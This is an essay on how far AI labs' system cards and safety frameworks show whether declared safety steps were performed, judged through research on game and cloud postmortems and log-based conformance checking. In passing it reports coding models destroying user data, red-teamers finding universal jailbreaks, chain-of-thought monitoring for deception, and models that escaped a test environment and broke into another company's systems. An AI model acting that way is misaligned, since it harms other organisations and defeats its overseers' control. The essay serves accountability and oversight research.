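# Declared and actual development process at AI labs: what system cards and release documents can show, judged by software postmortem research

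## Declared process, actual process and the documents that describe them

Companies that train large AI models publish safety policies in which they promise to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards if they find any. When they release a model, they publish another document describing the tests they ran and the safeguards they built. Most outsiders have little besides these two documents to judge whether a company did what it promised. Software engineering researchers have worked on a similar problem with ordinary software. They use developers' published accounts of their own projects, and sometimes project logs, to try to work out how the team actually built the software.

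OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Before OpenAI's own staff use such a model on a large scale, the company must have safeguards against misalignment, in which the model works towards ends its developers did not intend. Staff describe these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, which goes to an internal committee but not to the public. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. The only public evidence of whether the safeguards existed was a few paragraphs in OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI and a watchdog group were soon in open dispute over those paragraphs, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim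 it violated California’s new AI safety law*. How much can a reader learn from a few such paragraphs alone?

### The basic terms

An organisation's declared process is the steps it says in advance that it follows, and its actual process is the steps its people carried out on a given project or release. An AI lab's declared process is mostly in its safety framework, a published policy, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, on which risks the lab tests for and which safeguards each result triggers. A system card, which some labs call a model card, is a report on a model's testing, risks and safeguards that the lab publishes with the model. The release documents are system cards, risk reports, launch posts and later corrections to them.

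In a postmortem, people who were involved in a project or a failure write about what went right and wrong. Researchers also use conformance checking, in which they compare a record of what happened with a model of what should have happened and list the deviations.

Labs keep changing a model while they test it, so some terms from AI training are needed too. In reinforcement learning, developers let the model attempt tasks and reward the successful attempts, which makes the model more likely to act that way again. OpenAI, for instance, had noticed that its coding models were more likely to destroy data when they encountered a user's edits. During the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.3-Codex, it therefore simulated a user who made conflicting edits and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone.

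Labs save versions of a model, called checkpoints, during training. A test result applies to the checkpoint the testers used, which may not be the model that customers get. In December 2025 and January 2026, red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) tested one of the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex on checkpoints of earlier models. OpenAI disclosed this and added that a newer model could change some results, "but likely not significantly".

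A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Human or automated monitors can check it for signs of deception, and a lab may count this monitoring among its safeguards. OpenAI began monitoring chains of thought in this way before it released GPT-5.

### Why no project runs as its documents describe

In *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986), Parnas and Clements argued that the actual process of designing software never matches the declared one. In the process that textbooks recommend, the team writes down everything the system must do, derives a design from that, and derives the program from the design, as a mathematician derives theorems from axioms. Parnas and Clements give seven reasons why nobody has ever worked this way.

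1. The people who commission a system do not know exactly what they want, and cannot tell the designers all that they do know.
2. Designers learn many of the relevant facts only while they build. Some of those facts invalidate earlier decisions and force the team to backtrack, and because the team tries to save finished work, it may end up with a design that nobody would have chosen at the start.
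3. Even with every fact on the table, people cannot take in that much detail.
4. Outside events change the project midway.
5. People make mistakes.
6. Designers bring favourite ideas with them from earlier projects or from a class, and sometimes take on a project in order to try one out.
7. To save money, teams reuse software that somebody wrote for another purpose. It is good enough, but the requirements alone would not have led to it.

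Most of this applies to AI labs too, and the point about learning while building probably matters more there. A lab finds out what a model can do by training it, so its safety framework has to prescribe safeguards for abilities that no model has yet shown. In 2025 OpenAI had not specified which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, and wrote that it expected to update its framework before it had such a model. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared a new version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the company's Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

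Parnas and Clements still recommend that a team follow the ideal, rational process as closely as it can, and then write the documents it would have written had it followed that process completely. This is what they mean by faking it. They see five benefits. Designers who face an overwhelming task get guidance on what to do next. They come closer to a rational design by attempting the process than by improvising. An organisation with many projects can hold better reviews, and move people and software between projects, if they all use a standard procedure. Managers can measure progress against the ideal. Outsiders can review the project more easily, and Parnas and Clements consider regular outside review essential to good management.

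The team still describes the product honestly. It corrects any error it finds, along with every later document that depends on the corrected one, and if it changes the design after delivery, it rewrites the documents as though the new design had been the original. Parnas and Clements compare this with mathematics, where authors publish a polished proof rather than the tortured process that led to the first one, because readers want to know whether the theorem is true. Readers of software documentation likewise want to understand the programs, "not to relive their discovery".

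Somebody who reads a system card to check up on a lab wants to know how the work actually happened, or at least whether the lab ran a given test before it released the model. A rationalised document leaves that history out. Parnas and Clements remark that even the small examples in textbooks show what the author "wishes he had done, not what actually did happen". An orderly account is therefore weak evidence of an orderly process, because a team that followed only half the steps would also write one if it took Parnas and Clements's advice to rationalise the document.

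The advice also suits safety work only partly. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Parnas and Clements left testing and review out of their description because these "belong in the real process, not the ideal". But testing and review make up most of a safety framework. A team loses little by writing a design document late, provided the document is accurate. Testing a model for dangerous abilities a month after release, however, is not equivalent to testing it before release, however good the write-up.

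Two of their rules would help a sceptical reader a good deal if labs followed them. One is that a team missing some piece of information should say so where that information belongs in the document. OpenAI did this in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card when it disclosed that it had run only 34 of the 40 challenges in a public benchmark of hacking skill because of infrastructure problems. The other rule is to record every alternative the team considered and rejected, with the reasons. A system card written that way would include the safeguards the lab considered but decided against.

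### Work products

Parnas and Clements also recommend that the written description of a process name, for each stage, the product that the team should work on next, the criteria it must satisfy, the kind of people who should do the work and the information they should use. Without this, they write, only "mindreaders" could manage the process. A work product here means a dated document, log or result that a step should leave behind and that an outsider can use to check the step. A promise that staff will submit a report on cyber risk to a named committee before release provides for a work product, while a promise to take cyber risk seriously does not.

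OpenAI's framework does fairly well by this standard. Before deployment, staff compile the results of automated tests into a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report should cover how severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work, the remaining risk and any notable limits of the information. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, reviews both reports and makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides. The framework defines its criteria more loosely than the documents it requires. It gives examples of safeguards but warns readers not to take them as "a definitive checklist". OpenAI has since gone further in the same direction, arguing in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

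These work products circulate inside the company, so outsiders rely on what it publishes. When OpenAI announced the framework, it promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. In the framework itself, it also promises information about the safeguards for models above the High threshold, but allows itself to publish everything in "redacted or summarized" form. The reader of a system card therefore has a summary of the work products, prepared by the organisation under review, and has to guess what happened at any step the summary omits.

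### What can have become of a declared step

A reader can sort each step of a safety framework into one of four classes by checking it against the release documents.

- Performed. The lab carried out the step as declared. Usually the evidence is the lab's own statement, and only sometimes a work product that others can inspect.
- Performed differently. The lab carried out some version of the step: on an earlier checkpoint, say, or later than declared, or with part of a test missing.
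- Not performed. There is positive evidence that the step did not happen, such as an admission by the lab.
- Unreported. The release documents contain nothing about the step, whether or not the lab performed it.

"Unreported" differs from the other labels because it describes the documents, not the work. The company may have done an unreported step in full, in part or not at all, and the reader cannot tell which. A critic who counts the step as skipped and an admirer who assumes it happened are both relying on their opinion of the company, since the document supports neither conclusion.

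Disputes about a framework's wording are a separate problem. A lab and its critics may agree on everything the lab did but disagree about whether it deviated, because they disagree about whether the framework required the step for that release. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is largely about wording. More evidence about what happened inside the company would not settle such a dispute, though a clearer framework might have prevented it.

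### Who writes postmortems and system cards, and what they risk

The methods that software researchers developed for postmortems work somewhat less well on system cards, because different people write the two documents for different reasons. *Are the Old Days Gone?* (Politowski, Fontoura and colleagues, 2020) uses developers' published postmortems to reconstruct how studios built 20 video games. Managers or senior participants commonly write a postmortem right after a project finishes, so that the group can learn from it and plan the next one. All 20 postmortems came from the website Gamasutra, where authors mainly followed a template with sections on what went right and what went wrong. Since readers expect the bad news, a developer who admits to a botched schedule probably loses little. However, all 20 games reached the market, so abandoned projects are missing, and Politowski and colleagues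 concede that some postmortem authors may have hidden the truth.

A system card comes from the company as a whole, which publishes it with the model while trying to win customers and before anyone knows how the model will behave in wide use. Labs do include unwelcome results. OpenAI reported that, while it was preparing GPT-5.3-Codex, red-teamers found six complete universal jailbreaks, methods that consistently got past the safeguard under test. That result concerns a safeguard, though, and system cards have no customary section for problems in the lab's own conduct, such as a test that started late. The report a lab writes after an incident is closer to a postmortem. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reported that OpenAI promised one in July 2026, after its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another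 AI company, Hugging Face.

Game developers write their postmortems largely for each other, while a lab's safety documents have a more mixed readership. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra begins with a numbered list of the most important things to know, evidently for people who will not read the rest. Safety researchers want to see which controls the company has promised. Regulators are now readers too. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to explain how its practices align with California's law on frontier AI and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act (OpenAI, 2026).

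California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them, and bars them from making misleading statements about their compliance. Nolan reported in February that penalties could run into millions of dollars. In July Nolan described the Preparedness Framework as a voluntary commitment, which is mostly consistent with the law, because a lab chooses what to promise and is then legally bound by it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, summed up the obligation as adopting "a voluntary safety plan of your choice", being honest about it and changing it when necessary.

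A lab under such a law has a strong reason not to write anything false in a system card, so a plain statement there that it performed a step is more credible than the same statement in a document without legal consequences. The lab has an equally strong reason not to admit skipping a step. If it did skip one and did not amend its framework in time, its easiest remaining options are to write nothing about the step or to argue that the framework never called for it.

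## How researchers reconstruct a development process from postmortems

Game companies rarely show researchers their plans, schedules or logs. Hussain, Asadi and Richardson (2018), in *A Holistic Look at Requirements Engineering in the Gaming Industry*, attribute this to competition, since a company that reveals how it works may lose its advantage. Researchers who want to know how teams actually build games have therefore turned to the postmortems that developers publish. They have to search these for evidence of the process, because developers do not write postmortems to document it. Developers write about the combat system, the publisher and the seating plan, and mention in passing that they planned too little or tested too late.

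### From 63 articles to 20 diagrams

Politowski and colleagues describe one way to reconstruct a development process from postmortems in *Are the Old Days Gone?* (2016). They wanted to test a game producer's remark that "the old days are gone", by which he meant that nobody can plan three years of work in advance any more. The "old days" are those of the waterfall process, in which a team finishes each phase before starting the next and delivers the whole product at the end. In an iterative process, the team works in short cycles, each of which produces a feature that is ready to use. Agile methods are iterative. In Scrum, the best known, the team works through a shared list of tasks, the backlog, in short periods called sprints. Politowski and colleagues also allow for hybrid processes, which typically use waterfall before and after the main production phase and iteration during it, and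 for ad hoc processes, which a team makes up for one project as it goes along.

Their method has six steps.

1. They collected the postmortems that Gamasutra had published since 2010, which came to 63 articles.
2. They compiled 682 search terms from software engineering literature and glossaries.
3. They searched the articles for these terms with a text-mining program and kept the 20 postmortems with the most matches.
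4. They read the 20 in full and took a note, with a quotation, wherever the author mentioned an activity, a role, a document, a working habit or anything else to do with process. This gave 498 notes, from 8 for *Electronic Symphony* to 49 for *Trine*.
5. They drew a diagram of each project in BPMN, a standard notation for business processes in which boxes stand for activities and arrows for their order. A fixed list of element types told them what could go into a diagram: activities, phases, documents, stores of ideas or bugs, habits such as cutting features, and characteristics of the team. If the postmortem's author called something a problem, they marked it in red.
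6. They used the diagrams and quotations to give each game two labels, one for the type of process and one for whether the team followed agile practices.

Searching for terms favours teams that describe their process in textbook language. A team that has just adopted Scrum will probably mention sprints and backlogs, but a team that worked without a clear process may write mostly about working late. This could inflate the share of agile projects, although "milestone" and "requirements" are textbook words too, so the size of the effect is hard to guess.

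In their diagrams, Politowski and colleagues distinguish explicit activities, which the postmortem's author declares, from implicit ones, which the researchers infer. For example, if a developer writes that players kept getting lost in the third level, somebody must have watched people play, even if the developer doesn't mention a playtest. Such inferences are often reliable about whether an activity happened, but much less reliable about when it happened, how long it lasted, or whether the team did it once or every week.

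Readers of system cards make the same kind of inference. If a lab reports that a safeguard failed in 3% of attempts, it must have tested the safeguard, but readers can't tell from the figure alone whether the test came before or after the release decision. Timing is often what matters most in a safety framework, so an implicit activity is rarely enough evidence to count a declared step as performed.

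Politowski and colleagues use notation that distinguishes what developers declared from what was inferred. Their table of results gives each game its two labels but does not show whether each label rests mainly on declarations or on inference.

### One game, from quotation to label

*Kingdoms of Amalur: Reckoning* is a large role-playing game from 2012. Its executive producer, Fridley (2013), in *Postmortem*, is the person who wrote that the old days are gone, so the sample includes the very project that prompted the claim. Politowski and colleagues took 19 notes from the article. Applied to Fridley's text, their element types give something like this:

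| What Fridley writes | Element in a diagram | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| In sprint planning sessions, artists came up with their own tasks and time estimates | Activity: sprint planning | Explicit |
| The publisher's laboratory brought in members of the public to try unfinished parts of the game | Activity: usability testing | Explicit |
| Everyone on the team could add items to the backlog | Store of ideas: backlog | Stated |
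| The team knew within 24 hours what had changed | Activity: daily meeting | Implicit |
| Preproduction was "entirely too short" | Phase: preproduction, in red | Stated |

Including a daily meeting in the reconstructed process is a guess. Scrum teams normally hold one, and Fridley praises the "day-to-day accountability" that Scrum brought, but he never mentions a meeting. He also never describes a full sprint, so drawing production as a loop of sprints relies partly on general knowledge of Scrum and on his statement that the studio ran "pure Scrum for the entire development".

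Politowski and colleagues' diagram shows a short preproduction phase to settle the game's main vision, followed by several complete development cycles. They labelled the project iterative and agile, and present it as a typical iterative process.

The label fits but is incomplete. Fridley also reports "good old-fashioned waterfall scheduling", which the managers used to show the team what pace it had to keep. The studio had fixed its budget and schedule before it decided to make combat the game's main attraction, so it could not anticipate how many more animators and designers it would need. Fridley covers only two and a half years of a five-year history, during which the studio changed owners twice and changed the project's name and core features three times. He leaves out the two earlier versions as false starts, so researchers can model only the part of the project he chose to describe.

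The evidence is thinner for *Scooby-Doo! First Frights*, which Politowski and colleagues present as a typical waterfall project. Goodfellow (2010), in *Postmortem*, never names a method. Politowski and colleagues write that waterfall projects have no intermediate deliverables, yet Goodfellow says the team spent most of preproduction on one, a "vertical slice", which was a finished sample of the game with 15 minutes of gameplay. Waterfall is a reasonable reading because her account moves from preproduction to production and she regrets that the team did not plan more at the start, but a different coder might have chosen another label.

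In two other cases, the developers named their method but the researchers labelled it differently. In the excerpts that make up Game Developer's *Postmortem* (2009) of *Brutal Legend*, executive producer Caroline Esmurdoc writes that the team was using Scrum within the first few months. Politowski and colleagues call the project a hybrid because, in their reconstruction, the team iterated only during production and switched to waterfall near the end to finish the remaining features and put the parts together. This is a small example of comparing declared and actual process, although the researchers do not present it as one.

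The *Spider-Man* entry appears to be an article by the game's lead programmer, Fristrom (2013), in *Postmortem*. Fristrom calls the team's methodology "code and fix", roughly the programmers' term for having no methodology. He also lists many semiformal habits, including daily automatic builds and a corkboard of weekly task cards borrowed from an agile method. Politowski and colleagues labelled the project hybrid and agile. The article is a reprint from August 2002, so their cut-off of 2010 evidently applied to the date on the website. Their study of whether older development practices have disappeared therefore includes a project from 2002 or earlier.

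### What the counts support

Politowski and colleagues classified 11 of the 20 projects as iterative, 6 as waterfall, 2 as hybrid and 1 as ad hoc. They found agile practices in 9 projects, 7 of them iterative and 2 hybrid.

The study's results and conclusion give the share of iterative processes as 55%, or 11 of 20 projects, but its abstract says that at least 65% of projects applied iterative practices. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but adding the two hybrid projects gives 13 of 20, or 65%. Both numbers are defensible, since a hybrid team does iterate during production. A later paper by the same group cites the 65% as the share of agile processes, which was 45%. It also says that at least 35% of teams used hybrid or ad hoc processes, but those made up 15%, and 35% is the share of waterfall and ad hoc projects combined. It is safer to quote the study from its table of 20 games.

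Twenty games are also too few to say much about shares. Wilson's formula, a standard way to put a confidence interval around a proportion *p* from a small sample of size *n*, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For the waterfall projects *p* is 0.3 and *n* is 20, and the result is 0.33 ± 0.19, or roughly 15% to 52%. The same calculation for the 11 iterative projects gives 34% to 74%. So the sample is compatible with a world in which waterfall is a minority habit and with one in which half of all teams use it. It does not establish that most teams iterate.

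Even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, because the formula requires a random sample of the industry, and these 20 projects are not one. Their developers volunteered to write in public, every game shipped, and the researchers picked the articles with the most process vocabulary. A lecture at the American university WPI cites a warning from Noel Llopis, who had studied game postmortems, that authors also leave out what they cannot say in public, such as that the boss was incompetent. No formula can correct for these biases without information on the teams that wrote nothing.

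Politowski and colleagues conclude that the old days are gone "but not completely", and their sample is good enough to support that modest claim, since even a few clear but unrepresentative cases of waterfall show that it has not disappeared. They also claim that iterative practice is increasing, but showing this would require data from at least two points in time, and they have data from only one.

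The researchers tested a claim about an industry. They did not check whether each team followed the method it had declared at the outset. A postmortem usually cannot support such a check, because the same person describes both the method and the work in the same article, after the fact. A researcher would need a declaration made before the project, and preferably a record that the team did not write for publication, such as the logs that other software researchers use.

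### What developers mention, and what they take for granted

Other researchers have used the same material to study a simpler question, what developers say went well and badly. Washburn, Sathiyanarayanan and colleagues, in *What Went Right and What Went Wrong*, started in 2016 with a much larger set of 215 Gamasutra postmortems. They excluded 60 as off-topic, for instance because the author described only one tool or a conference visit, and analysed the other 155.

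The researchers began with 12 categories from an earlier analysis by Ara Shirinian. Two of them then read postmortems in three weekly rounds, adding a category whenever something did not fit and going back over earlier articles to apply it. They stopped at 22 categories, including scope, testing, budget and publisher relations. After that, the two coded about 40 postmortems a week between them and met weekly to check that they still understood the categories in the same way. They do not report how often they would have coded the same passage identically, so readers have to rely on the meetings as evidence that the coding was consistent.

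| Went right | Share of postmortems | Went wrong | Share of postmortems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game design | 50% | Obstacles | 37% |
| Development process | 43% | Schedule | 25% |
| Team | 40% | Development process | 24% |
| Art | 39% | Game design | 22% |

Teams that praised their process had typically planned before they started, built prototypes and worked iteratively, while teams that complained about it had mostly skipped the planning. The advice to plan, prototype and iterate is not new, but developers do not seem to benefit much from it. Brian Reynolds of Big Huge Games wrote after *Rise of Nations* that the studio had underestimated its schedule because it had not listened to the postmortems it had read. The studio later made *Reckoning*, whose preproduction was entirely too short.

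Washburn and colleagues find postmortem authors "very candid", and some evidence supports this. Alyssa Finley, for example, wrote that the developers of *BioShock* spent most of their time "making the wrong game". *Game Developer* magazine also told contributors that it would not accept articles that sugar-coated what went wrong, according to instructions that appear in Coding Horror's *Game Development Postmortems*. Labs publish system cards without an editor who sets such a requirement.

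A candid postmortem can still be incomplete. The percentages show only how often developers mentioned a topic. Developers list testing as a success if they are proud of it and as a failure if they regret the lack of it, but those who tested in the ordinary way may not mention it at all. Washburn and colleagues sometimes overlook this. They found that 30% of developers who published their own games listed testing as a success, against 19% of those who worked with a publisher, and concluded that the self-publishers "performed better testing". But the shares who listed testing as a failure were nearly the same, at 11% and 13%. An equally good explanation is that publishers often handle testing themselves, so developers who work with them have less reason to list it as a success. Readers of system cards can easily make the same mistake, because a lab that devotes ten pages to a test may simply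 write longer documents than its rivals.

Postmortems sometimes omit even basic facts. Gamasutra's usually end with a table of project data, yet only 73% of the 155 gave the length of development and 81% the size of the team. Probably few of the writers who left out team size had any reason to hide it.

The omission of things too normal to mention also affects an earlier study of 20 postmortems by Fábio Petrillo and colleagues. According to walker's (2009) summary for game archivists in *What Went Wrong?*, the study found that the most common problems were unrealistic scope and features added along the way, each with a frequency of 75%. Missing documentation had a frequency of 40%. Overspending and crunch, the long overtime before a deadline, had a frequency of only 25%, although people in the industry describe both as universal. Hussain and colleagues also report that these two problems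 were less significant than the literature had suggested.

Crunch may have been rarer than its reputation suggests, but Fridley's postmortem shows how a count of problems could miss it. He reports "lots of mini-crunches" throughout the development of *Reckoning* and some more at the end, but lists them under what went right because they had replaced one long "death march". A researcher who counts only complaints would record no crunch for that game. The sample is also too small for broad conclusions, as walker points out, and a single participant wrote each account. Fristrom admits to a "lead programmer bias" and expects that the producer or the design lead would have written a much different article about *Spider-Man*. *Dataset of Video Game Development Problems* (Politowski, Petrillo and Guéhéneuc, 2020) continues the Politowski group's work by giving other researchers a collection of reported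 problems.

### Asking the developers whether the diagram is right

The obvious way to check a reconstructed process is to show it to the people who did the work. The 2016 survey left this for future work. Politowski, Fontoura and colleagues did it in *Learning from the Past* (2020), as part of a larger project to build a program that recommends a development process for a new game based on similar past games.

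The researchers gathered 234 postmortems and read the 100 most recent. Only 55 contained enough information to reconstruct a process. The other 45 were mainly about game design or gave too little detail about the team and the project. The earlier study could not show how often reconstruction fails, because it had kept only the articles richest in process terms. The 55 postmortems yielded 913 different elements. Postmortems seldom show when an activity took place, so the researchers put question marks in the diagram where they could not work out the order.

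They then sent 20 forms to the postmortems' writers, asking whether the extracted process resembled the one they had used, which elements made no sense and whether anything important was missing. Seven replied, all agreeing with the reconstruction, and the researchers corrected a few wrong or misplaced elements. The developer of *Prune* wrote "Yeah, that's about right", but would have called the first six months preproduction. The respondent for *Slow Down, Bull* asked the researchers to swap early play testing and initial prototyping, since the prototype had to exist before anyone could play it.

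This is somewhat encouraging. Nobody rejected a diagram outright, and the corrections concern the order and naming of phases, where one would expect a reconstruction from anecdotes to go wrong. But 13 of the 20 did not answer. The respondents had written the postmortems, so they could catch a researcher's misreadings but were unlikely to volunteer anything they had preferred to leave out.

The rest of the project gives another reason for caution about the seven replies. The program recommends a process for a new project by comparing it with other projects on 61 variables, such as team size, genre and funding, and combining the elements of the most similar ones. Politowski and colleagues tested it on four games whose real processes the developers had already confirmed. On average, about 32% of the elements it recommended had been part of the real process. Based on the counts they report, picking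 elements at random would have scored about 29%.

Yet the developers who responded also generally agreed with the recommended processes and found them similar to what they had done. So developers accepted both a diagram of their own project and one pieced together from other people's projects, probably because most game projects look alike at this level of detail. Nearly everyone makes a prototype, iterates and tests. Asking developers whether a diagram is similar to what they did is therefore too easy a test. A better check would be to ask for something specific, such as the date of the first outside playtest, or to add a few false elements to the diagram and see whether the developer strikes them out.

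The poor score lends no support to assuming that an AI lab took a step missing from its system card, such as a test, because similar companies usually do. For these four games at least, predicting from what similar teams had done was hardly better than guessing. The test is rough, because the researchers matched elements that different authors had described in their own words, and another algorithm might do better.

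### Cloud outages and the missing causes

Companies that run online services also publish postmortems, usually after an outage. These are shorter and more technical than game postmortems, and they cover a few hours rather than a few years. For readers of system cards, their one advantage over game postmortems is that outsiders know an outage happened even if the company doesn't write about it.

In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (2016), Gunawi, Hao and colleagues studied outages at 32 popular services, including Gmail, Dropbox, Netflix and Amazon's cloud platforms. For each service and each month from January 2009 to December 2015, they searched the web for the service's name with the word "outage" and read the first 30 results. They found 1,247 news stories and company reports covering 597 unplanned outages. At least four authors reviewed each outage and tagged its causes, effects,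 repair and duration.

They did not speculate about vague explanations. If a company blamed "a configuration problem", a software bug might have corrupted the configuration or an employee might have typed in the wrong setting, so they tagged the outage with configuration and nothing else. This rule is stricter than that of Politowski and colleagues, who allowed themselves to infer implicit activities. A researcher who wants to draw a complete process diagram has to infer something, because otherwise the diagram will have gaps. A list of causes can include blanks, and leaving a blank is usually the honest choice when checking whether a company kept its promises.

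Gunawi and colleagues could not find a stated root cause for 355 of the 597 outages (59%), making unknown causes the largest category. Only 24% of the descriptions included how the company had fixed the problem. The length of the interruption was known for 69%, probably because customers can time an outage themselves.

Because so many outages have no stated cause, the ranking of the known causes is unreliable. Upgrades accounted for 54 outages, network failures for 52 and software bugs for 51. Human error accounted for only 14, which Gunawi and colleagues remark sounds positive compared with the much higher rates reported 15 years before. But its share of all outages could be anywhere from about 2%, if none of the unexplained outages involved human error, to about 62%, if all of them did. The true share is surely nowhere near the upper end, but the data cannot narrow the range. A company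 may also prefer to write "configuration" where an internal report would name a mistake by staff.

The gaps in the data are also systematic. Popular services attract more headlines and, according to Gunawi and colleagues, tend to publish more detailed reports. One social network in the sample had 23 outages a year, far more than most of the others, which they attribute mainly to the company's own press releases. A simple count therefore makes the most open company look the least reliable. For this reason, Gunawi and colleagues hid the names of the services in their statistics and asked readers not to compare the services. Anyone who ranks AI labs by the number of problems they admit to faces the same difficulty.

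When companies did explain their outages, the reports could be very informative. Gunawi and colleagues studied why services fail even though their operators duplicate every important component. They found that the duplicates help only if the system detects the failure, the software that switches to the backup has no bugs, and the backup itself works. Without the reports, readers would have known only that the companies had backups, not that monitoring software had missed a memory leak, a switch to backup generators had failed, and pairs of network devices had failed from the same bug.

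Some reports reveal that staff did not follow a declared step. In Microsoft's account of a 2014 outage of its Azure cloud, as Gunawi and colleagues relate it, an operator departed from the upgrade procedure and switched on a new setting across the whole infrastructure. The setting applied to one type of storage, but staff had tested it on another. The change exposed a bug that brought services down. A checklist with the entry "tested before rollout" would have looked fine because a test had taken place, and it took a detailed account of the failure to show that the test was on the wrong type of storage.

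Accounts this detailed seem to be the exception. Data centre industry analysts at Uptime Institute reported in *Annual outage analysis* (2019) that providers are sometimes "disarmingly open" about their failures but more often offer little or no commentary, and sometimes do not admit to an outage at all. They considered compulsory reporting unlikely. Gunawi and colleagues were more positive, writing of an "era of providers' transparency", and *Large-scale Measurement and Analysis of Cloud Service Reliability* (2016) also relies on incident details that cloud services publish. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025) still describes cloud services as having no standard evaluation of reliability, unlike cars, which American safety agencies assess.

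These accounts are compatible, since researchers can learn plenty from the 242 explained outages even if the 355 unexplained ones justify criticism. Gunawi and colleagues could count the unexplained outages because their list of outages did not depend on the companies' willingness to explain them. Researchers who study game postmortems have no such list. They cannot say how many teams skipped promised playtests, because nobody recorded which teams had promised any. For AI labs, the safety framework can serve as the list, and a reader can count the steps that go unreported. But unlike a Gmail outage, which customers notice within minutes, a test that does not run goes unnoticed outside the lab.

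## What software studies find when declared practice is checked against logs

Software teams often unintentionally record the steps they skip. Most programmers keep their code in a version control system, which stores every change, or commit, with its author and time. On sites such as GitHub, a programmer usually proposes a change in a pull request for a colleague to review before it enters the main branch, the shared copy of the code. Many teams also have a server build and test the program after each change and log the result. Nobody writes these logs to make the team look good, so researchers have used them to check what teams say about their own work.

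### Turning a rule into a query

*Evaluating Design Conformance Through Trace Comparison* (Anderson and Reza, 2026) counts a run of a process as conforming if its log contains every step that the process model requires and no step that it forbids. In a test on a small demonstration system with three deliberate deviations, the checker flagged 18,912 of 100,000 requests. Planting known faults is a good way to test a checker, but the deviations in real projects aren't known in advance, so somebody has to look at what the checker finds.

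Zazworka, Stapel and colleagues, in *Are Developers Complying with the Process*, proposed a cycle for doing this with people's work.

1. A manager and an analyst write down the rule, list the records that the project already keeps, and decide which pattern in those records would violate the rule.
2. A program searches the records for that pattern.
3. The analyst looks into each violation, if necessary by interviewing the developers, to find out whether it is real and why it happened.
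4. If the rule raised false alarms, the analyst corrects it. If the violations are real, the manager either enforces the process harder or changes it to fit what people do.

The analysts tried the cycle on a five-day programming course in Hannover, with 14 students in two teams. One rule came from test-driven development, in which programmers write the test for a component before the component itself. The first version of the rule flagged Java interfaces, which contain nothing to test, so the analysts excluded them. Under the corrected rule, the students had written the test first for 23 of 47 components. The true number could be lower, because the analysts could see only when students submitted their files. A student who wrote the test last but submitted both files together would have been counted as writing the test first.

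Another rule required students to refactor, or tidy up their code, throughout the project. Zazworka and colleagues could not find a textbook definition of how much refactoring is enough, so they defined violations loosely, for example as no refactoring during the whole project. They found no violations, but 7 of the 14 students later said they had refactored once or never. Checking a vague rule can turn up no violations whatever people do, and a safety framework's promise of "appropriate" testing is similarly vague.

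Matthies, Kowark and colleagues (2016), in *ScrumLint*, built a tool on the same cycle for a university course in Scrum. The course had 40 participants, who produced 1,802 commits and 379 user stories (short descriptions of features to build). Each of the tool's ten rules consists of a database query, which lists the violations, and a formula, which turns them into a score from 0 to 100. For instance, a team should plan only as many stories for a sprint as it can finish. The query lists stories that have been in the backlogs of several sprints, and the score is

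max(0, 100 − 100 × (*v*/*n*) × *s*)

where *v* is the number of stories on the list, *n* the number in the current sprint's backlog, and *s* the average number of sprints the listed stories have been in. If 2 of 20 stories are on the list and they have been in three sprints on average, the team scores 100 − 100 × 0.1 × 3 = 70.

The 70 depends on a formula that the designers chose and users can change, so it is mainly useful to a team tracking its own progress. The list behind it is better evidence. *Agile Metrics for a University Software Engineering Course* (Matthies, Kowark and colleagues, 2016), by the same group, describes a story that had sat in the backlog of every sprint because the tutors had overlooked it among hundreds of others. The group also warns that a team without violations has not necessarily followed the process perfectly.

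### A worked example

Suppose a team has declared that a second person approves every change before it enters the main branch. A query can check this by listing every change that was merged before anyone other than its author had approved it. Here is an invented week of data.

| Change | Author | Entered main branch | Approval on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana | Mon 10:05 | Ben, Mon 09:50 |
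| 2 | Ben | Mon 15:30 | Ana, Mon 14:45 |
| 3 | Update script | Tue 02:00 | None |
| 4 | Chris | Tue 11:20 | Ana, Tue 16:40 |
| 5 | Ana | Wed 23:40 | None |
| 6 | Ben | Thu 14:00 | Ben, Thu 13:58 |
| 7 | Chris | Fri 16:10 | Ana, Fri 16:09 |
| 8 | Ben | Fri 17:30 | None |

The query flags changes 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, so only three of the eight changes seem to conform. The analyst then inspects each violation.

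- Change 3 is a false alarm. A script updates the version number every night, and the team never meant the rule to cover it. The analyst adds an exception.
- Ana approved change 4 five hours late, so the team performed the step differently from how it had declared it.
- Change 5 repaired a crash that had taken the team's website down. Ana was alone, and waiting for a reviewer would probably have done more damage. It is still a deviation.
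- Ben approved change 6 himself, so nobody performed the declared step.
- In the message attached to change 8, Ben writes that he went through it with Ana at her desk. If Ana confirms this, the review took place and only the record is missing. If she can't remember, the analyst has to leave the question open.

Excluding the script's update leaves seven changes. Three conform, three deviate and one is open, so conformance is either 43% or 57%, depending on what Ana remembers about the open change. The query alone gave 38%.

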